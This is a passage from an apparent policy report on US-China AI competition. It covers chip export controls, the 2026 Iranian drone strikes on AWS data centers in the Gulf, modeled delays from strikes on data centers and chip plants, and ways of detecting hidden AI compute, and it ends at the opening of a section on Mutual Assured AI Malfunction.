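Anthropic replies that China's big programs to support its chip industry, such as Made in China 2025, began years before the controls. It adds that the compute gap appears to be widening despite this spending, citing a forecast that Huawei's output will fall from 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2% in 2027.

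China's refusal of the H20 supports the first reply. A government that turns down foreign chips it could buy wants self-sufficiency for its own reasons, and would probably pursue it even if the United States lifted every restriction. But the controls may well have strengthened those reasons by showing how quickly a supplier can cut China off.

The widening gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because Huawei's share is falling largely because it is running out of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI also estimates what Huawei could make using only Chinese HBM.

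| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei, using Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte of memory | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute produced | About 200 times | About 100 times |

The output that Huawei can sustain without foreign memory would grow about eightfold over two years, to just under a million H100-equivalents a year. Nvidia's output is expected to grow about fourfold over the same period, so the gap is shrinking on this measure. Nobody can tell how much of Huawei's growth would have happened without the controls. Both sides of the argument can be right, because China is becoming less dependent on foreign suppliers but remains very far behind them.

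### Whether a chokepoint can last for decades

The chokepoints look fairly secure until about 2030. Epoch AI does not expect China to produce its own advanced lithography machines before then. Huawei plans to work around the lack of these machines by stacking layers of logic circuits, but its first Ascend chip built this way is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia is expected to ship stacked chips. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as it could get from Chinese suppliers in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would still produce only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia.

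The outlook after 2030 depends as much on politics as on engineering. The American position relies on companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, and their governments would have to support the controls for decades. Rhodium Group considers China the only country with a credible path to a high degree of self-sufficiency. American policy has also been unsteady. In less than two years, the United States issued and abandoned a worldwide licensing system, banned and then allowed the H20, and relaxed its rules on selling chips to China before tightening those on renting them.

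If China were the leading AI power, it could use its control of rare earths and magnets to slow an American build-up of robots and weapons. Chip factories also need some of China's raw materials. But the United States already has access to the most advanced chips, and it would have a strong incentive to find other sources of the materials, just as China is now building up its own supply of memory chips.

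Even if chip controls preserved the leader's relative advantage, they would not stop the rival's AI from improving. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2030. That would be less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028, but more than half of what Nvidia will make in 2026. With that many chips and four more years of improvement in algorithms, China could train models far more capable than the best models of 2026.

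The controls would have to become far more effective to delay a rival by decades. If compute requirements fell only threefold a year, a leader relying on compute alone would need about 59,000 times as much as its rival (3^10) to stay ten years ahead, and about 3.5 billion times as much (3^20) to stay twenty years ahead.

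## Attacks on data centers: the Gulf in 2026 and a model of a full campaign

Export controls keep new chips from a rival, but the rival can keep using the chips it already has. Attacks on its data centers would take those away. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain. This was possibly the first time anyone had targeted such facilities in a war, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. Iran was not trying to stop an AI program, so the attack is mainly evidence of how easily data centers break and how long they take to repair. No state has attacked another's whole AI industry, so estimates of what that would achieve have to come from a model.

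### Three damaged sites

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, at first reported only that "objects" had hit one of its UAE sites and started a fire. The fire department cut power to the building and its generators, as 404 Media reported. On 2 March AWS confirmed that drones had directly struck two of its UAE facilities and that another had landed near one in Bahrain. AWS said the damage included broken structures, disrupted power and water damage from fighting the fires (Fortune, 2026).

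AWS divides each region into availability zones, which are separate enough that one should keep working if another fails. w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war* reports that the strikes badly impaired two of the three UAE zones. The third kept running, although some of its services depended on the damaged zones. Banking, payment, ride-sharing and food delivery services went down. The American military runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude model on AWS but did not disclose whether the attack affected it.

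AWS underestimated how long repairs would take. It first forecast that recovery would take at least a day, as the networking company Alkira told its customers in *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026). By 3 March AWS expected recovery "to be prolonged", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Drone activity disrupted AWS's Bahrain region again later that month, according to w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026).

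A ceasefire began on 8 April, but five months later the sites were still mostly offline. On 15 September AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in one of the UAE zones. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) adds that the whole Bahrain region was effectively offline and that AWS was still replacing equipment. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports that some customers in Bahrain and the UAE lost data permanently.

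### What Iran gained

Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. It used a few cheap drones to disable expensive buildings for more than half a year. The UAE was well defended and had shot down 2,265 drones and 551 ballistic missiles by 10 May, but an ordinary data center has little protection against the few that get through. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) explains that an attacker can take a large cluster offline by disabling its cooling, transformers or generators.

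But such damage may leave the chips intact. The owner can then repair the building or move the chips to another one, so an attacker that counts every disabled site as destroyed will overestimate its success.

The attack did little damage to Amazon as a whole. Most customers restored operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. Amazon plans to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure, so three facilities are a small loss. A country under a full campaign would have a harder time recovering, because its companies could not rely on dozens of undamaged sites elsewhere.

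About a month after the strikes, Iran named Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and other American companies as possible targets in the Gulf, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. In April its armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, a $30 billion computing cluster under construction near Abu Dhabi and a much more important target than those Iran had already struck. The video included a map of the site. Its location was not public, but two people familiar with the project confirmed it to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Iran did not carry out the threat.

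Stargate UAE is the first part of a planned 5-gigawatt campus. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) estimates that the completed campus would use about a quarter as much electricity as the whole UAE uses now. The government originally wanted to build it all on one 26-square-kilometer site. According to people briefed on the plans, it will now probably spread most of the data centers around the country and is considering putting some underground or inside mountains. It also plans to add drone interceptors, jammers and backup power. Work on the first phase continues.

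Observers disagree about how much the attack hurt the Gulf's AI industry. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, argued in May that Iran had wanted to make people hesitate to build there and had failed. But according to MEPEI, a research institute, American envoy Steve Witkoff said the Gulf now carries a "risk premium". In September *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article, reported that OpenAI had still not signed a lease for the UAE campus, although officials had announced the company as its first tenant. OpenAI told Reuters it was making good progress. So far, the attack seems to have made private companies more cautious without changing the government's mind. It has also led the UAE to plan a campus that would be harder to destroy.

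### A model of a larger attack

In September 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published a report that raised military strikes on Chinese data centers as a way to stop China from reaching human-level AI first, according to OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), a machine-written database entry. The entry adds that critics called the idea reckless.

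One researcher has built a quantitative model of how long such strikes would delay the United States or China. It starts with a capability target, either an AI that does AI research better than the best humans or superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly everything). The researcher measures each target in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. If a new method halves the calculations needed for a given result, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute.

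The model then needs a forecast of how many chips each country will have. The researcher used Romeo Dean's forecast for worldwide growth and relied mostly on Epoch AI data for each country's share and the sizes of its data centers. In the model, China's share of the world's compute falls from about 14% at the start to 9% by the time of the attack, because the researcher expects the United States to close off some of China's legal imports, smuggling and overseas rentals. The American rule of November 2026 on rented chips makes that assumption more plausible than it was a year earlier.

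In the model, software progress depends on compute, which researchers use to run experiments and, increasingly, the AI systems that help design them. An attack on data centers therefore slows the discovery of ways to train AI with less compute, in addition to removing the chips for training the next AI system.

The researcher varied how much compute the attacker destroys, whether it also hits chip production, whether it keeps attacking, and how the defender uses its remaining chips.

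| Attack | What the attacker destroys | Result in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Largest data centers | 50 to 90% of existing compute | Very little delay |
| Chip supply chain | The plants that make and package advanced chips | A peak delay nearly ten times as long, but little effect late in development |
| Both | Existing compute and chip plants | A similar peak, but the attack remains effective for longer |
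| Both, with no end | 90% of compute at first, then 90% of new compute every month | Much the longest delay |

The researcher estimates that attacks on compute would delay a country by roughly one to five years, and by no more than three if they came in the last year before superintelligence. Even a delay of a few years would require hitting several dozen data centers and chip plants, by a conservative count, and a single site may contain several buildings and power connections that the attacker must destroy separately.

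### Why chip plants matter more than data centers

Destroying data centers has a weak effect because fast-growing supply soon replaces the lost chips. Suppose a country's compute grows 2.25-fold every year, and call today's amount 1. After t years it will have added 2.25^t − 1. If an attacker destroys 90% of today's chips but the suppliers survive, the country will have 0.1 + (2.25^t − 1) after t years. It is back to 1 when 2.25^t = 1.9, which takes ln(1.9)/ln(2.25) years, or about nine and a half months.

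Without the attack, the country would have had 1.9 times today's compute by then, so it is still well behind its old schedule. But it keeps catching up, because each year's new chips outnumber all the chips it lost. By the time it needs five times today's compute, the attack has delayed it by only about two months.

An attack on chip plants works the other way round. The table below shows the delay if the attacker destroys 90% of existing compute, cuts new supply to a tenth of what it would have been, or does both. The table leaves out software improvements.

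| Compute the country needs (today = 1) | Data centers only | Chip plants only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 months | None | 34 months |
| 2.25 | 5 months | 27 months | 34 months |
| 5.06 | 2 months | 31 months | 34 months |

Destroying the chip plants causes no delay if the country already has enough chips for its target, but it causes a delay of more than two years if the country still has to double its supply. Destroying both leaves the country with a tenth of its planned compute at every date, which keeps it ln(10)/ln(2.25) years, or about 34 months, behind its plan.

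The attacker would have few chip plants to hit. The researcher writes that the world has ten or fewer of the most advanced chip and packaging plants, and that destroying them would probably prevent more than 90% of new compute for years. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that moving this work from Taiwan to the United States would take years, which makes a long interruption plausible. But if the companies that build chipmaking machines survived, the country or its suppliers could order replacement machines, and the delay would be shorter than the table implies.

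### Pooling the chips that survive

A country that has lost most of its chips can give the rest to its best AI developer. Normally, several companies compete for chips, and each uses many of them to serve customers. In the model, the government gives 90% of both surviving and new compute to the leading developer, which uses all of it for research.

Suppose that developer starts with 20% of the country's compute and uses 37% of it to serve customers, the proportion the model assumes at the start. That leaves 12.6% of the country's compute for research. An attacker then destroys 90% of the country's compute, and the government pools what is left. The developer now has 9% of the original total for research, so its research compute has fallen by less than a third.

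In the model, pooling the surviving chips nearly cancels the delay from a combined attack on data centers and chip plants. An attack on chip plants alone can backfire. If every installed chip survives and the government pools 90% of them, the developer in the example has about seven times as much research compute as before. The researcher warns that a Chinese blockade of Taiwan meant to slow American AI might instead frighten the American government into giving its leading developer more compute than it would otherwise have had.

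On chip controls, CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that national totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough compute in one developer, and that China already has enough chips to match a training cluster of about 100,000. But putting the chips in one place makes them a bigger target, which the attacker can hit again. The defender could spread them out, but would then have to coordinate training between distant sites.

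Pooling also has a drawback that is not included in the model. Businesses, hospitals and government agencies would lose much of the AI they rely on while the country was at war. A government that believed its survival depended on superintelligence might accept this, but one that saw AI mainly as a source of economic growth probably would not.

### Early attacks and late evidence

Attacks on chip plants work best years before a rival reaches its target, when the rival still lacks most of the chips it will need and a few strikes can do a lot of damage. But at that stage the attacker has little evidence that the rival will ever build a dangerous AI, let alone use it to dominate others. Forecasts of AI progress vary widely, and few governments would start a war because of one.

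The evidence becomes much stronger once the rival has AI with obvious military uses. By then the rival has installed most of the compute it needs, so destroying the chip plants achieves little. The attacker has to hit data centers all over the rival's territory and gains three years at most.

American planners had a similar problem in the 1940s. The Soviet bomb project was easiest to attack when they knew least about it, and they did not expect a Soviet bomb until 1953. The problem is somewhat less severe with AI, because a rival's models are often sold publicly, so outsiders can test them. But a state that expected an attack would have good reason to keep its best models secret.

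The timing also affects how useful the delay is. An attacked country would probably move its AI projects into protected sites under military control and concentrate on capabilities that could defeat the attacker. The attacker would have gained a few years but made its rival more determined. It might hope to use those years to make AI safer or negotiate limits, but having just bombed the other country would likely make negotiation harder.

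### Testing the assumptions

The model assumes that the defender keeps building data centers on its original schedule, but private companies might not. Investors and insurers are wary of buildings that may be bombed, and the unsigned OpenAI lease suggests that damage to even three sites can make a customer hesitate. If an attack cut the yearly growth in a country's compute from 2.25-fold to 1.5-fold, replacing a 90% loss would take 19 months instead of nine and a half.

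A government could pay for the buildings itself, and one that thought AI was worth a war probably would. The UAE's response modestly supports this, since its government controls the campus project and is going ahead with it. But the UAE is very wealthy and had not lost most of its industry. A country fighting a major war would also need the money, concrete and electricity for other things.

Rapid software progress is another important assumption. The researcher concludes that attackers cannot deny superintelligence indefinitely as long as AI keeps speeding up the search for better algorithms. Even without such acceleration, software progress greatly shortens the delay. If compute requirements fall threefold a year, at the slow end of the range Barnett reports, and the attack does not slow this progress, the 34-month delay in the table shrinks to about 14 months. If they fall 60-fold a year,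 it shrinks to under six.

Those figures understate the delay if software progress depends on compute, as the model assumes, because a country left with a tenth of its chips would discover new methods more slowly. It could still use whatever foreign researchers published, so a leader that wanted the longest possible delay would have to keep its own methods secret as well as bomb its rival's data centers.

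The model also covers only compute and leaves out the loss of researchers through death or emigration. Killing many of a program's leading scientists could slow the program for years, and an attacker disappointed by the results of bombing data centers might be tempted to do it. But this would make the attack far more provocative, and thousands of other people would still know the methods.

Other omissions favor the attacker. The researcher specified the share of compute destroyed rather than simulating air defenses, missed targets or faulty intelligence. According to Brookings, stronger buildings, underground sites and air defenses may not reliably stop a long series of attacks by cheap drones. But Iran attacked targets a short flight away, while most American and Chinese data centers are thousands of kilometers from the other country. Cheap drones could reach them only if launched nearby,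 so most of the attack would need long-range missiles or bombers, which cost much more.

### Attacks without end

Only continued destruction comes close to suppression. In that scenario, the chip plants produce a tenth of the planned chips and the attacker destroys 90% of those as they enter service, so 1% of the planned supply survives. By the same arithmetic as before, again leaving out software, this delays the country by five to six years.

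This delay eventually ends because the calculation assumes that the surviving 1% of the chip supply keeps growing 2.25-fold a year. A campaign that destroyed every new chip plant might also stop that growth. If the supply stayed fixed at 1% of what the country would have added in the first year, the country would need 72 years to replace the chips it lost, and better software would be its only quick way to advance its AI.

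*Against racing to AGI* argues that sabotage is implausible as a way to permanently halt AI progress, because better algorithms and hardware do not depend on big clusters in particular places. This argument is convincing for a single attack but less so for an unlimited campaign, since researchers with almost no chips can't test many ideas. The attacker's harder problem is keeping up the campaign. Destroying 90% of new compute every month for fifty years would take 600 rounds of attacks, each against sites the defender had tried to hide.

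CSIS's *Unpacking Iran’s Drone Campaign in the Gulf* explains that long drone campaigns depend on factories for new drones, good targeting and coordination with other weapons as much as on the drones. An attacker could sustain such a campaign for a few months or years. But the defender would know that the attacks would never stop, and would have every reason to strike back at the attacker's factories, air bases or data centers. A defender with nuclear weapons could also threaten to use them.

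### Why China would find it harder

A campaign to destroy the other side's data centers would be harder for China than for the United States, which has about seven times as much AI compute. If the United States destroyed 90% of China's compute, it would have about 70 times as much as China. China would have to destroy about 86% of America's compute just to match it.

China would also have to hit more targets, much farther from its bases. The American military has allies and airfields near China, while China has little ability to attack the American mainland with conventional weapons. In the model, an American campaign would be very difficult and a Chinese one almost infeasible. An American counterattack on China's smaller stock of compute could easily leave China further behind than before it attacked.

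Taiwan is the exception, because its chip plants lie within easy reach of China's missiles. China could do more to slow American AI by destroying those plants than by hitting any data center in the United States. It would have to do so before American companies had installed the chips they needed, and it would risk prompting the pooling that could leave the leading American developer better off.

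The researcher points out that China would also hurt itself by destroying Taiwan's chip plants, because much of its own compute comes from Nvidia chips made there, whether it imports, smuggles or rents them. But American policy is reducing that harm, since the more effectively the United States cuts China off from those chips, the less China has to lose.

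## Finding a hidden AI program

A leading power can bomb or sabotage a data center only if it knows where the building is. Estimates of how long attacks would delay a rival usually assume the attacker knows this, but a rival that feared attack would try to hide part of its AI program. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows how large a secret project could grow before they noticed it. Public research suggests that a state would have great difficulty hiding a site with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents (each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip), but might be able to hide one with 10,000 to 100,000. Barnett puts the compute needed to train a leading model today in the same range, and the compute needed to match any given model is falling.

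### Satellite images and electricity use

According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI usually first learns of a data center from public sources such as company announcements, news reports, social media posts and existing databases. Its researchers then study permits and company documents, and check satellite images for three features that distinguish a data center from a warehouse: cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. The number and size of the fans indicate how much heat the building gives off, and therefore how much power its chips use. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers found a large patch of cleared land there and recognized the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

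This method works well on companies that aren't hiding their data centers. In November 2025 Epoch AI's database covered about 15% of the world's AI compute, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By 3 December 2026 its coverage had reached 46%, although Epoch AI thinks the true share could be from 30% to 79%. Most of the sites are in the United States, where permits are often public.

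Finding a hidden data center is much harder without leads. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* warns that even very large data centers may look too ordinary for analysts to find from scratch. Satellite images are better for following construction at a known site. For example, in April 2025 the developer of a data center in Ajman, in the UAE, announced that it had completed the steel structures. An image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August.

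*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data center can be before each detection method fails. It puts the limit for satellites at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw 10 megawatts. A site of that size fits into about 2,000 square meters but needs cooling towers or large chillers, which few buildings that small have. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same chillers as a hospital or supermarket. One with 100 fits into a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning, and even the sharper cameras on aircraft would show nothing unusual.

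The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single test. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built a program to recognize data centers. It identified every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The test therefore provides no evidence about sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Four misses are also too few to show that small sites are undetectable, since a program that could recognize a third of them would still miss all four about 20% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure depends on one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

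Some large sites are hard to recognize even though nobody has tried to hide them. Epoch AI notes that a standard Amazon data center has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as newer chips pack more power into the same space.

A state that deliberately hides its data centers has better odds of avoiding detection. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. Based on Epoch AI's cost estimates, the servers and networking equipment for a 100-megawatt site would cost about $2.6 billion. That falls between the $1 billion of chips that Amodei thinks a state can hide and the $10 billion he thinks it would struggle to hide.

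The builder would also have to keep the site running. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) argues that the seabed is a less likely hiding place than an underground site or a disguised industrial building, mainly because large training runs need constant repairs. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips. According to the paper, satellites have their best chance of noticing an underwater site during construction and maintenance. On land, too, a finished data center changes little from month to month, so a state that completed its hidden site before anyone was looking would have avoided much of the risk of detection.

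Electricity use can also help reveal a data center, which draws a large, steady load day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. But smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines do the same, and Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts. The searcher would also need records from electricity companies, which a rival government would be unlikely to provide, and a state can power a secret site off the public grid. Electricity data would be most useful for checking a building that already looked suspicious in satellite images.

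### Following the chips

Tracking chips may be easier than searching for the buildings that hold them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips because few companies make advanced AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners.

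Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. This gives a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, but the limit is ten times the largest site they think a state might hide. Investigators could also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is.

American investigators would learn less from sales records as China made more of its own chips, and those records already omit smuggled chips. If China were the leader, it would probably need spies to see the customer records of Nvidia and TSMC.

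Cooperation between rival states would make a hidden AI program much easier to find. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has described an agreement under which the United States and China would jointly track AI chips. *Introducing Plan A* reports the group's estimate that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, which would leave about 300,000 of today's 20.2 million hidden.

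The group also estimated how much compute China could secretly set aside if it began a year before such a deal. The estimate, quoted in a comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, ranges from 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute, with a middle estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. That number is so high because the scenario is set in a future with far more chips. The estimate also doesn't account for the chance that the United States would discover the project later, and the group stresses that it is very unsure of the result. A leading power acting without its rival's consent would have no inspectors and would probably lose track of a larger share of the compute.

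### Intercepted messages and people who talk

Intercepting a data center's communications reveals little about its training runs. The chips exchange enormous amounts of data during training, but over the site's internal network. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, traffic with the outside world is modest and intermittent, and a developer can remove even that by isolating the network.

The people who build and run the site still have to communicate with one another and with suppliers. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that AI is undermining the security of electronic communications and predicts that intelligence officers will return to older methods, such as leaving messages at hidden locations. Members of a secret AI project could also avoid electronic messages, but this would slow their work.

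A defector can reveal what satellite images can't show, including a project's purpose. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, count whistleblower programs among the few methods that would need no new technology. But the success of these programs depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* adds that the risk of a leak grows with the secret's importance as well as the number of people who know it.

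Governments can also encourage people to report hidden programs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests offering whistleblowers and their families asylum, along with rewards modeled on an American program that has paid more than $2 billion since 2010 to people who report financial crimes. A leading power could make such offers to a rival's researchers without an agreement with their government.

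### Biopreparat and Fordow

The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made medicines and vaccines. It secretly developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, wrote that it employed more than 30,000 people.

Western governments had grounds for suspicion. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a separate military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed that explanation. The program stayed largely secret for about sixteen years, until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989 and revealed its scale.

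Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow stayed secret for a much shorter time. Iran was building it by 2007, and possibly earlier. In September 2009 Iran told the IAEA about the plant, and four days later the American, British and French leaders announced that their intelligence agencies already knew about it. American officials said they had been watching the site for years and thought Iran had disclosed it because it realized it was being watched. The plant had not yet enriched any uranium at that point.

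The difference is probably largely because one government could explain what outsiders saw more easily than the other. Vaccine and bioweapons factories use similar equipment, so a photograph of a Biopreparat building proved very little. Fordow's tunnels, dug into a mountain at a guarded site, were much harder to explain, especially since foreign agencies were already watching Iran's nuclear program closely. A large AI data center under construction is as conspicuous as Fordow was, but like Biopreparat's factories, it has many innocent uses.

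Biopreparat also suggests that relying on defectors is risky. Even if it had averaged only 15,000 employees, they would have worked a combined 240,000 years before one of them exposed it. At that rate, a secret AI project with 1,000 staff could expect one such defection every 240 years. The rate for AI would probably be much higher, because Soviet scientists could rarely travel and most of Biopreparat's staff knew only a small part of what it did. AI researchers also often have friends and former colleagues abroad. But a government could restrict their travel too, and divide the work so that few of them understood the whole project.

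Both programs eventually became public, as did Iraq's after the Gulf War, but they may not be typical, because nobody can count the secret programs that foreign agencies never found.

### Knowing what a data center is doing

A rival may be able to train a forbidden model without hiding a building. China, for instance, could use one of its many large data centers that serve ordinary customers. Baker and colleagues therefore treat searching for hidden sites and monitoring known ones as separate problems.

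Monitoring a known site is technically promising. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested whether a power meter could reveal a training run that an operator had disguised as inference, the work of answering users' requests. The chips in a training run repeat the same cycle of calculations together, which makes the site's power use rise and fall in a regular rhythm. The test caught most disguised runs within a day. The best disguise in the study escaped detection about one time in seven after a day, but it required 93% more compute to train an equally good model.

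*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) also proposes placing devices on every data cable entering or leaving a site to record a fingerprint of all the traffic. An auditor could later demand the original data and use the fingerprint to check that the operator had not altered it. This would make it harder for the operator to get the results of a secret training run off the site.

Both methods need equipment inside or beside the data center, and a rival is unlikely to let the state suppressing its program install any. Baker and colleagues describe six approaches and suggest that only one, national intelligence, may work without the other state's cooperation. A leader that relied on satellites could count a rival's data centers, but it would have to guess which ones were training forbidden models or treat all of them as targets.

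### Why the threshold keeps falling

The table shows how quickly better algorithms could shrink a forbidden project below the size outsiders can detect. It starts with a task that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today and uses the lowest and highest yearly improvements Barnett reports. It assumes that the training run always takes the same amount of time.

| H100-equivalents needed | When, at a 3-fold gain a year | When, at a 60-fold gain a year | Detection of an unconcealed site |
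|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Today | Today | Very likely |
| 10,000 | 2.1 years | 7 months | Likely |
| 1,000 | 4.2 years | 13 months | Difficult |
| 100 | 6.3 years | 20 months | Almost impossible from outside |

At the slower rate, the requirement falls tenfold about every 2.1 years (log 10 / log 3). It might fall more slowly for hidden programs if new algorithms continue to help mainly the largest training runs.

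Better chips lower the threshold further because they do more work per megawatt, and a site's heat and electricity use can reveal it. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one Google data center has 199,000 H100-equivalents and uses 237 megawatts for its computing equipment. It projects that the site will have 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028, or 2.7 times as much compute per megawatt. At today's ratio, a task that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents takes about 119 megawatts. If algorithms improved threefold a year for two years, the same task would need about 11,000 H100-equivalents, which would take about 5 megawatts with the improved chips. A rival without access to those chips would need about 13 megawatts at today's ratio.

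This makes a fixed ceiling on a rival's AI very hard to enforce. To keep the same chance of catching a violation, the leader would have to find sites a third the size of the previous year's. Within a few years it would be looking for something the size of a supermarket's cooling system, and any site it had missed earlier could do more with the same chips.

A leader that only wants to stay ahead has a much easier task. Suppose it trains its best model on 100,000 H100-equivalents while a rival secretly uses 10,000. If algorithms improve threefold a year and the rival learns of every improvement immediately, the rival is about two years behind. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the compute used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, mostly because developers built larger supercomputers. If the leader grows its compute at that rate for three years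 and the hidden site doesn't grow, the leader will have about 690 times as much compute and the rival will be almost six years behind.

By then, however, the rival could use its 10,000 H100-equivalents to train a model that would take 270,000 to train today. The rival would have passed the leader's present level but fallen further behind the leader. Whether that matters depends on what the leader fears. A rival six years behind might be unable to win a war, but if its model could help design a biological weapon, it would still be dangerous despite the leader's better model.

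### Dividing the work

A rival could also divide a training run among several smaller sites. This used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange so much data. In early 2025, Clark reported in *Import AI 398* that Google DeepMind had made distributed training about 100 times more efficient in its use of network capacity. Twenty sites, each with 5,000 H100-equivalents and drawing about 5 megawatts, could in principle do the work of one site with 100,000. Scher and Thiergart give this as a reason to track chips instead of data centers.

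Splitting the project creates new ways to detect it. Data that would have stayed inside one building has to travel between sites, and eavesdroppers could detect that traffic. More sites also mean more builders, guards and deliveries. If each of the twenty sites had an independent 5% chance of being discovered each year, the leader would have a 64% chance of finding at least one in a given year (1 − 0.95^20). But finding one site would deprive the rival of only a twentieth of its compute, unless it led investigators to the others.

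Research into better algorithms can be done on an even smaller scale. Scher cites an analysis that found researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less than 8 H100-equivalents. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. A state could lose all its large data centers and still search for ways to train models on fewer chips.

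Many ideas that work on a few chips fail in large training runs, and several of the most important innovations help large runs much more than small ones. A hidden team limited to small experiments could therefore find many promising ideas without knowing which were worth using. To find out, it would have to use more chips, which would make it easier to detect, or wait for developers elsewhere to publish their results.

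### What could help the searcher

If the best models continue to need ever larger sites, a rival that wants to match them will have to build a conspicuous one. Spotting it could warn the leader that the rival was about to catch up, though it wouldn't help enforce a fixed ceiling on rival programs. The warning would be less reliable if distributed training kept improving.

Experts may also be hard to hide. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to the most advanced AI. If many of them left their jobs or stopped publishing at the same time, foreign agencies might notice. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov realized that Western physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. AI companies already keep much of their research private, so a lack of publications is weaker evidence of a secret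 project now than it was in 1942. AI systems may also take over much of the research, which would reduce the number of people a secret project needs.

The leader's own AI could improve its surveillance, for example by comparing satellite images with shipping records, job histories and intercepted messages. This is the best reason to think detection might keep up with falling compute requirements, since weak clues together could expose a site that no single clue would. However, FAS regards automated searches for data centers as mostly conceptual, because the software would have to distinguish them from other industrial buildings.

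Even a very good detection system would produce many false alarms when searching for small sites. If it examined a million buildings and wrongly flagged only 1% of the innocent ones, investigators would have about 10,000 false leads to check, perhaps to find a single real site. Inspectors could visit the most suspicious buildings, but without them the leader would have to rely on more intelligence gathered from a distance, and an attack on the wrong building could start a war.

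## The threat to sabotage a rival's AI project

A state that had to bomb its rival's data centers and hunt for hidden ones year after year would probably give up or provoke a war. Threatening sabotage could take much less effort. If a rival expects to lose its most ambitious AI project to sabotage, it may never start that project, so no attack would be needed.

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks (head of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google), and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) built a strategy on this idea. They named it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stalemate in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

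### From spying to air strikes

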